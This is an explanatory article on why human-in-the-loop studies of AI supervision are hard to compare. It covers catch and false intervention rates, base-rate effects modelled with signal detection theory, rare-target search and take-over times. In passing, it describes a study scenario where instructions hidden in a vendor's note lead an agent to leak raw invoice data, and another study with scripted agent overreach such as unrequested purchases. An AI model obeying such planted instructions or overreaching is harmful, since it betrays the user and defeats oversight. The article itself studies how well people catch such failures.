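# Why human-in-the-loop safety studies are hard to compare, and what would make their results reproducible

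## What a human-in-the-loop safety study tests

In human-in-the-loop supervision, an AI system does a piece of work and a person decides whether the result takes effect. For example, a programmer reviews an AI agent's code before releasing it, or a traveler's software assistant asks permission before paying for a ticket. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software. Lawmakers and companies treat this supervision as a safeguard. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and developers commonly build agents that stop and ask before taking an action with outside consequences.

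A human-in-the-loop safety study is an experiment that tests whether a person supervising an AI system prevents or corrects its errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's corrections become training data. A user of an AI agent may now do all three at once. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it is reliable in a given case.

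Approving an AI system's output is a different task from monitoring the system, so experimenters have to measure the two differently. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, defines human oversight broadly as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it to reduce risk. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a speaker at the seminar, distinguished the human "in the loop", who approves the system's output, from the human "on the loop", who watches the system run and can step in. A remote supervisor of a fleet of driverless vehicles is on the loop. When a person approves outputs, the experimenter can count the decisions, because there is one for each output. A person who monitors does nothing most of the time, so the experimenter has to measure whether they step in at all, and how quickly.

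In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list several forms of human approval, including approving a plan, confirming a single transaction and inspecting the finished product, and note that the person sees different information in each. A user who approves only an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its later commands.

### Four parts and three rates

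Any human-in-the-loop safety study has four parts. The task is the work the person supervises, with its setting, time limits and stakes. The AI system consists of the model, the software around it, the screen the person sees and the errors that appear on it. Some of these errors are the system's own, and others are planted errors, which the experimenters put into the output on purpose. The people are the participants, with the skill and motivation they bring. The measure is what the experimenters count as success.

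Zhu and Cai draw a similar distinction for tests of agents in general. They attribute a result to a configured system, which consists of the model, the software that manages it, the environment and whoever delegates the work. Their reason is that changing the commands available to an agent can alter its performance even when the model stays the same. A study of supervision adds a person to that configuration and measures how that person performs.

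Three rates describe most of what such a study can find:

- The catch rate is the share of the AI system's errors that the person detects and acts on.
- The false intervention rate is the share of the AI system's correct outputs that the person wrongly rejects or overrides.
- The base rate is the share of the AI system's outputs in the study that are wrong.

Suppose an agent submits 100 payments for approval and 20 of them are wrong. The reviewer blocks 15 of the 20 wrong payments and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The base rate is 20%, the catch rate is 75% and the false intervention rate is 10%. A catch rate means little alone, since a reviewer who blocked every payment would score 100% but would also block every correct payment. The base rate affects the share of rejections that are justified. In this example, 15 of the reviewer's 23 rejections are justified, or about two in three. If only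 1% of the payments were wrong and the other two rates stayed the same, about one rejection in 14 would be justified.

### A specimen: "Looks Fine to Me"

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab tested whether people notice a coding agent's mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described lapses in their own checking most readily when they talked about programming, so the researchers chose a programming task. Programming also let them check objectively whether the work was correct.

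The study recruited 44 people who knew basic Python. Six served as a pilot group and two had incomplete sessions, which left 36 participants aged 19 to 35. Six of these rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced.

Each participant worked through six short assignments. In each one, they read a brief, asked the agent to write one function, and could then read the code, edit it, run it on invented inputs or question the agent about it. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could submit it. The researchers stated plainly in the introductory instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. The assignments came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. Between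 rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed.

The silent defects were small. In an assignment named Conflicts, the function had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The planted error was one character. The code merged two classes if the second began at or before the end of the first, instead of strictly before, so it combined back-to-back classes. In Billing, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted. A participant could expose that error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

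Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, a catch rate of 39%. The rate varied widely by assignment, from 8% in Conflicts (1 of 12 participants) to 75% in Billing (9 of 12). The rates for the other four assignments were 25%, 33%, 45% and 50%. The researchers had seen no sign of these differences in the pilot. If they had written six assignments like Conflicts, they would have reported that people hardly ever catch a coding agent's silent mistakes.

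More skilled programmers also resolved a larger share of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (8 of 14). The beginner and advanced groups had too few defects to give precise rates. Experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, made no detectable difference.

Participants usually did not realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed.

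Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from a complete absence of checking. In 23 cases, though, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they failed to see what it meant. In 4 more cases they recognized the defect but failed to repair it. Counting recognition instead of repair would raise the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

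Four of every six pieces of code were wrong, a base rate of 67%. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false intervention rate, although they could have calculated one from the 72 assignments with correct code, so readers cannot tell whether the participants who caught more defects also changed more of the correct code.

### Why a study with people is hard to run again

Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed scoring rules that let different groups compare their scores. Zhu and Cai describe two benchmarks for agents. WebArena consists of imitation websites that a laboratory hosts on its own machines, with programs that check the outcome of each task. OSWorld has 369 tasks in real desktop applications inside a virtual machine, which the laboratory can reset after every attempt. Anyone with the software and access to the model can repeat the test as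 many times as they need.

Participants cannot be reset to the state they were in before a study. In the programming study, the catch rate for silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. In an interview, one participant reported checking more carefully after the first round's results suggested "a trap in the questions". Practice may also account for part of the rise. Either way, Dissanayake and colleagues could not repeat the study with the same 36 people and expect the same results. They would need new participants, who would differ in skill and in how much they cared about the outcome.

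A second laboratory would also need the agent, the interface, the hidden checks and the planted defects. Researchers in human-robot interaction face the same difficulty, because their experiments also combine people with purpose-built machines. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Gunes, Broz and colleagues, cites a count of the 800 papers at a large robotics conference in 2017. Only 16 pointed to source code that someone could get to run, and 15 of those needed extensive extra work first.

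Gunes and colleagues propose separate words for the different ways of doing a study again:

- To repeat a study is to run it with everything the same, including the research team, the place and the sample size. This checks the reliability of the measurement.
- To replicate it is to change something minor, for instance by having an independent team run it or by drawing on a different pool of participants.
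- To reproduce it is to make a larger change, for instance to the materials or to the kind of people who take part. In a direct reproduction an independent team matches the original procedure as closely as it can, in order to see whether the finding holds up. In a conceptual reproduction the team varies the procedure on purpose, to learn for whom and under what conditions the finding holds.

The original researchers would be repeating the study if they put another 36 Python programmers through the same sessions. Another laboratory would be replicating it if it used their software and recruited its own programmers. A group that rebuilt the interface and the six assignments from the published description would be attempting a direct reproduction. A group that tested whether accountants catch an agent's silent errors in a spreadsheet would be attempting a conceptual reproduction.

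A failed close replication casts doubt on the original finding, but when a conceptual reproduction fails, the finding may still be true in its original setting. Gunes and colleagues describe an experiment in which a hidden driver makes a car look as if it drives itself. A team that ran it in Europe confirmed earlier results on how people's responses vary with the size of the group they are in. The same team then ran an online version and found that participants believed less in the car's autonomy than people who met it in person. "Replication" is also used more loosely for most of these cases, to mean running a study again with new participants to see whether the result recurs.

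### The same four parts in other studies

Other researchers who tested people supervising AI agents in 2026 asked a question similar to the programming study's, but their work differed from it in all four parts. It did not replicate the programming study in any of these senses.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays a running record of its steps. The researchers let the agent make its own mistakes instead of planting errors.

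In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The most common error in the aquarium task was estimating a child's ticket price that the agent could not find. Half of the participants whose agent did this did not notice.

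In the second study, participants judged the agent's finished answers with the help of one of three kinds of summary. When an answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text with citations, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study.

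In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary record of steps and four with a new display built around the list of requirements. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as a meaningful improvement.

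Readers can calculate the rates behind these figures from the published averages. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with both the ordinary record and the new display. They wrongly rejected two of 24 correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display, which accounts for all of the small gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the ordinary record, at 3.6.

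In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a more domestic setting and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

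What counted as an error was partly a matter of judgment. The script classed a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, but 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Some of those who allowed the call may have been glad of it, whereas nobody wants a billing program that ignores refunds. For this reason, Yan treats what the task authorized and what the participant preferred as separate standards, and the blocking rate is based only on what the task authorized.

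*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reduced supervision to single decisions. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a harmless-looking file, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

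The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers on each. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests, a catch rate of 45%. Those whose screen spelled out the combined consequence of the agent's steps approved 24.2%, a catch rate of 76%, but their false intervention rate was also higher, at 14% compared with 8%. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller screen, both a small fraction of the time participants in the programming study spent on each assignment.

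| Study | Task | Errors and base rate | People | Catch rate | False intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hand over a working Python function | Planted defects, 67% | 36 people with basic Python or better | 39% (silent defects only) | None given |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Judge a web agent's finished answer | The agent's own mistakes, 50% | 12 technology employees | 54% with either display | 8% and 0% |
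| Yan, approval of every action | Supervise a personal assistant for a simulated day | Scripted overreach, 39% | 34 people from outside the software industry | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approve or deny single requests | Scripted harmful requests, 50% | 80 volunteers | 45% to 76%, by screen | 8% to 14%, by screen |

The catch rates in the table don't show that people supervise a personal assistant better than a coding agent. The task, the system, the people and the measure all differ from one row to the next, so the effect of any one of them can't be isolated from these figures. The studies also define a catch differently. Participants in the programming study had to find the defect and repair it, while those in the other three only had to say no.

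All four rows do have a known number of errors to divide by, because the experimenters scripted the output or checked it beforehand. Live work has no such count, because the errors arise as the work is done. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on real X-ray experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three successive experiments. These rates are much lower than those in the table, but the person was not the only check. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of all errors, many of them its own. Any error that no one noticed would also be missing from the total, so catch rates from live work look better than they are.

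Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) say in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies that use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures. They add that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real-world settings.

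## How the simulated task sets the result

In a controlled study, the experimenters decide how often the AI system is wrong (the base rate), how much time the supervisor has and what the consequences of a mistake are. They also decide whether a warning sounds, what other work the supervisor does at the same time, and how much practice comes first. Any of these choices can change the result, even with the same AI system and participants. The effect of the base rate is the easiest to predict, because a well-established theory describes how it affects the share of errors the supervisor catches.

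### A worked example: one supervisor, two base rates

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence. Applied to supervision, it assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the supervisor, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct outputs look odd, so no threshold perfectly separates wrong outputs from correct ones.

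Suppose suspicion of correct outputs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suspicion of wrong outputs follows the same curve shifted to the right. The distance between the two means is the supervisor's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). It measures how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, reflects that readiness.

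A supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 who considers a missed error and a false intervention equally bad would make the fewest mistakes by rejecting any output that is more likely to be wrong than correct.

If half of the outputs are wrong, the threshold lies where the two curves cross, halfway between the means, at 0.75. The average wrong output is then 0.75 standard deviations above the threshold. In a normal distribution, this puts 77% of the wrong outputs above the threshold, so the catch rate is 77%. By symmetry, 23% of the correct outputs also lie above the threshold, so the supervisor judges 77% of all outputs correctly.

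Now suppose that only 5% of the outputs are wrong. There are then 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so rejecting an output is the better bet only if its suspicion level is more than 19 times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. For two normal curves that are 1.5 apart, the ratio of their heights at suspicion x is e^(1.5x − 1.125). Setting this to 19 and taking logarithms gives 1.5x = 1.125 + 2.944, so the threshold is 2.71. The average wrong output is now 1.21 standard deviations below the threshold, and only 11% of wrong outputs and 0.3% of correct ones exceed it and are rejected. Overall accuracy is 0.05 × 11% + 0.95 × 99.7%, or about 95%.

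The supervisor can tell wrong from correct exactly as well as before, and overall accuracy has risen from 77% to 95%, but the supervisor now approves 89% of the errors. A supervisor who approved everything without looking would also be right 95% of the time.

Costs enter the calculation in the same way as the base rate. The general formula is:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

R is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, multiplied by the penalty for a false intervention and divided by the penalty for a miss. If a miss is penalized 19 times as heavily as a false intervention, R is 19 × 1/19 = 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the threshold returns to 0.75, the catch rate to 77% and the false intervention rate to 23%. In 1,000 outputs, the supervisor catches 39 of the 50 errors instead of 6, but wrongly rejects 215 of the 950 correct outputs instead of 3.

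The table applies the formula to the same supervisor, with d′ = 1.5 throughout.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, relative to a false intervention | Threshold | Catch rate | False intervention rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1 | 0.29 | 89% | 39% | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.67 | 43% | 5% | 85% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
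| 1% | 1 | 3.81 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

The first row shows the programming study's base rate. If working programmers encounter one silent defect in every 20 functions, the theory predicts that even the same people would catch a much smaller share of defects at work than in the experiment.

Experimenters can also work backwards to d′ from the catch rate and the false intervention rate. They convert each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtract the second from the first. Rates of 77% and 23% correspond to +0.75 and −0.75, and rates of 11% and 0.3% correspond to −1.21 and −2.71. Both pairs give a d′ of 1.5. Readers can't do this calculation for a study that reports only the catch rate.

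The supervisor in this example knows the base rate and adjusts to it perfectly. Real participants have to learn it from instructions, feedback or experience, and they may adjust less than the formula requires.

### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity mostly with visual search tasks, in which participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumor in a mammogram. These studies usually don't involve an AI system, but participants make the same kind of decision as a supervisor, and a missed target corresponds to an uncaught error.

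In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) pointed out that laboratory searches typically contain a target on 50% of trials, whereas about 0.3% of routine mammograms show a cancer. They compared frequent and rare targets in an artificial search task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials had one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

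Some of these misses may come from people pressing the wrong key. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, psychologists at Duke University, found that people searching for rare targets get used to answering "no" quickly, and often press that key even when they have seen the target. Participants missed fewer targets when they could correct their last answer. But hasty answers don't explain the whole effect. Kunar and colleagues note that when other researchers forced participants to respond more slowly, it did little to reduce misses.

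The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) against one with targets on about half of the trials. When targets were rare, participants' thresholds moved toward answering "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The worked example shows the same pattern. The threshold shift was larger when the two base rates were further apart, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

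The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 qualifying comparisons but could obtain usable data for fewer than half.

Feedback also had a large effect. In experiments that told participants after every trial whether they were right, the threshold moved about one standard deviation further than in experiments without feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "no" was right, which teaches participants to expect no target. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the rarity effect appeared only when participants received feedback. Many people who search for rare targets at work don't find out promptly whether they were right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the rarity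 effect.

However, participants can also learn the base rate by being told it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the images showed blasts. When that share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote amplifies the typical voter's tendency, which here was to miss blasts.

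Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes unlabeled images with images whose labels are already known, and gives feedback only on the known ones. The researchers kept the share of blasts among the unlabeled images at 20% and set the share among the feedback images to either 20% or 50%. Labelers whose feedback images were 50% blasts missed fewer of the blasts in the unlabeled images. A supervision study could produce the same distortion by accident if its practice round gives feedback and is full of planted errors, which may raise the catch rate in the main round.

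Professionals at work respond in a similar way. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which US airport screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when they were rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven manipulations against the rarity effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, like the fourth set, improved the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

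*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions were missed no more often than common ones, even by novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Signal detection theory supports that explanation. A supervisor with a d′ of 4 would catch 98% of errors at a base rate of 50% and 90% at a base rate of 5%. A study in which the errors are easy to spot will therefore make the base rate look unimportant.

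### Stakes

In the worked example, a larger penalty for missed errors canceled the effect of errors being rare. Participants in most laboratory studies lose little or nothing when they miss an error, so researchers have tried to raise the stakes artificially.

Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments with untrained participants, 20 in each condition. Participants missed fewer rare cancers in mammograms when the researchers first stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped participants who searched for letters on a screen, but made no difference to those who searched for cancers, perhaps because the cancer task already felt important.

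The researchers also gave some participants false feedback. In this experiment, 4% of the mammograms showed a cancer. After each block, participants in one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their d′ did not differ, so the criticism had lowered their threshold for reporting a cancer without improving their ability to tell cancers from normal tissue. Participants who read that they were doing better than average performed like those who received no feedback.

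Money has a similar but limited effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. When reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had more influence.

A typical laboratory study has a higher base rate than real supervision, which raises the catch rate, and lower stakes, which reduce it. Researchers can't tell whether the published rate is too high or too low unless they measure both effects.

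### Time, warnings, other work and practice

Research on automated cars has produced the largest collection of measurements of how quickly people step in when monitoring a system. This take-over time runs from a warning or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean or median take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this range with two experiments. In one, drivers had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, the car began a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

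To find out which settings matter, the researchers first averaged the differences found in studies that had compared two conditions directly. They then fitted a statistical model to all 520 values to estimate the effect of each setting while holding the others constant. The model's baseline is an urgent situation in a highly automated car. The driver is doing a visual task with free hands, the warning is a sound, and no other traffic interferes. The model predicts a take-over time of 2.15 seconds for this case.

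| Change in the setting | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available (in the model: low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Hand-held device in use | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with free hands, compared with no visual task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Sound warning, compared with a visual warning only (in the model: with no sound) | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
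| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Driver could anticipate the warning | −0.54 s | not included |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s | not included |

The within-study figures for sound warnings, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The two methods give the same direction for every effect they both cover, but different sizes for some, partly because the model multiplies times instead of adding seconds. A hand-held device lengthens the take-over by about 26%, which is only half a second when the situation is urgent and the driver is already fast.

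Available time has one of the largest effects on take-over time, and Zhang and colleagues explain it by distinguishing ability from motivation. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so a long take-over time may mean that the driver was slow or careful. A short one may be a bad sign, because several studies found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The same distinction may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although older people react more slowly. An older driver who is more cautious may take over promptly even when there is no need to hurry.

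Practice is an easily overlooked by-product of many study designs. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers went through several conditions, which gives researchers more data from each participant. But drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, a difference of more than a third of the average take-over time. The owner of a reliable automated car might not take over in an emergency for months, so their take-over time would be closer to that of a participant's first attempt than to the average of several.

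Some drivers never reacted, so they have no take-over time. Leaving them out of the average makes it look better than it should.

The term "take-over time" has also been used for two different things. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on handing control between car and driver. An influential 2013 paper used "take-over time" for the advance warning the driver receives, and called the driver's response "reaction time". A later international standard uses "take-over time" for the response. A "take-over time of seven seconds" can therefore be a setting the experimenters chose or a result they measured.

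### One interface, three tasks

All these settings can vary within a single task, but changing the task can matter even more, as the six assignments in the programming study suggested. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison because it used one design for three tasks.

The study recruited 225 online workers and assigned 25 to each combination of task and condition. One task was to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The other two were to sort satellite images into ten types of landscape and photographs of birds into ten species. Every participant judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answer, and some saw the answer along with a warning on the kinds of items the AI often got wrong.

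The AI system was a mock-up, so the researchers could set its accuracy. It gave the wrong answer on 1 of 20 ordinary items, 3 of 5 items from one difficult group and 4 of 5 from another. It therefore answered 22 of 30 items correctly, or 73%, in all three tasks. The researchers told participants that the system was 90% accurate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) quotes the results for reviews and birds. The satellite result comes from the original paper.

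| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Satellite images | 73% | About 90% | No significant difference from people alone |

The 69% and 90% figures for people with AI appear to come from the participants who also saw the warnings. In the original paper, the confidence interval for the gain from AI with warnings in the review task is centered on 14 percentage points, the difference between 55% and 69%. AI answers without warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

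A researcher who had run only the review task would have concluded that people do better with the AI system but should leave the decision to it. Results from only the bird task would have suggested that people and AI together do better than either alone, and results from only the satellite task would have suggested that the AI system makes no difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That fits the review and bird tasks, but it fits the satellite task less well, because people were much better than the AI system there and still gained nothing significant from it. Cabrera and colleagues think these people, who already scored 90%, had little room to improve and noticed the AI's mistakes without help.

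The effect of the warnings also varied by task. With birds, participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse on two similar woodpeckers than those who had no AI, and the warning removed this disadvantage. With reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the items they applied to. But because each review was either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time in the group where the AI was 20% accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Warning supervisors of a likely error does little to help if they can't judge the case themselves.

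### From the simulator to the road

If settings have this much influence, we can't assume a number measured in a simulator will hold in real use. Only 5 of the 129 driving studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues caution that drivers in a simulator may feel little risk, which could make them respond more slowly than on a road. They think the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its exact size in seconds.

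More realistic simulators did not produce clearly different times. The average was 2.67 seconds on desktop simulators, 2.84 seconds in more elaborate ones and 2.57 seconds in the most realistic group. But the last group combined the 5 real-car studies with 40 that used simulators on moving platforms, so we can infer little about real roads from this comparison.

In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues review road and simulator experiments. In a road experiment with a car that appeared to drive itself, participants reading a printed magazine took an average of 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, while those playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds. In a simulator experiment, the median time rose from 4.6 seconds without another task to 6.1 seconds with a magazine to read. Holding something delayed drivers by 1.5 seconds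 in both experiments.

The match in seconds may be a coincidence, because one experiment compared the magazine with a game and the other compared it with doing nothing. The absolute times differ by about a second, and Jarosch and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because experiments differ in equipment, scenarios and the response they time. A proper test would put comparable drivers through the same scenario in a simulator and on a road.

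Outside driving, the evidence that laboratory effects carry over to practice is mixed. Kunar and colleagues cite a study that found the rarity effect among medical professionals in a clinic, as expected from laboratory work. They also cite research suggesting that the well-documented laboratory decline in attention over a long session may not occur when professionals read real mammograms. So even the direction of an effect can fail to carry over if the laboratory lacks something that matters in practice, such as a patient whose health depends on the answer.

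Simulators are therefore better for comparing two designs, such as a sound warning and a visual one, than for deciding how many seconds of warning are enough. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time from their data. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and a driver who causes a crash may have been asleep.

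## How the AI system in the study sets the result

In a supervision study, experimenters can connect participants to a live model, show them output recorded or scripted beforehand, or have a hidden person play the AI system. This choice affects how precisely the experimenters know which errors each participant faced, and whether another laboratory could repeat the study. The result also depends on how the AI system's ability compares with the participants', because people can only catch errors they can recognize.

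### Live, recorded or played by a person

A live model comes closest to real use. Participants can question it, rephrase a request or ask for an explanation, as they could while the web agent worked in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. But the experimenters don't know in advance what the model will answer, so they can't be sure how many errors each participant will see.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with a live model and one with recorded answers. For the first, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had put every question to the model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, beforehand, and gave each participant three that it had answered correctly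 and one that it had got wrong. Participants chatted freely with the model before giving their final answers.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong beforehand, an apparent catch rate of 38%. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), breaks these cases down. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the chat, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by probing the model in different ways. The remaining 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one person who broke the rules by looking up the answer. Counting only the 40 gives a catch rate of 21%. That figure is uncertain because the model may have given the right answer in some of the 120 cases that participants got wrong.

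Recorded output removes this ambiguity because every participant sees the same errors in the same words, and the errors can still be ones the model actually made. However, participants can no longer cross-examine the model, which is how participants in the first experiment made most of their genuine catches.

Scripted output gives experimenters even more control. Cabrera and colleagues could set their mock system's accuracy for each group of items, and Yan could include overreaching actions that a good assistant might rarely take. But a script covers only the situations its writers foresaw. If a participant asks an unexpected question, the experimenters need a prepared way to deflect it or a live model to answer it.

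In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays the part of the AI system, as in the cars with a concealed driver described earlier. The person can respond to the unexpected and still make errors on cue, and researchers can study a system that nobody has built yet. But a human performer tires, varies between sessions and can't write a page of code in seconds. A second laboratory would also have to train its own performer, whose habits would become part of the AI system under test.

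### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one. Experimenters need errors that are beyond dispute, so they tend to choose ones that break an explicit requirement. Participants may also suspect a trap, as one did in the programming study. Errors may also be easier to catch when experimenters obtain them by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may do this badly, particularly if its training rewarded truthful answers.

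A planted error may also be harder to catch than one the model makes on its own. The silent defects in the programming study had to pass the automatic checks, which ruled out obvious mistakes. The researchers also placed each defect in otherwise sound code, whereas a model that gets an assignment wrong by itself may leave other clues, such as an explanation that doesn't match the code.

Natural errors have their own difficulty, because models are often wrong about obscure or badly documented questions, and people struggle to check those answers for the same reason. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to use both planted and natural errors in the same task and compare the catch rates. None of the studies described so far did this. Dissanayake and colleagues list their planted defects and controlled agent as limitations, and call for studies of naturally occurring failures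 in larger codebases.

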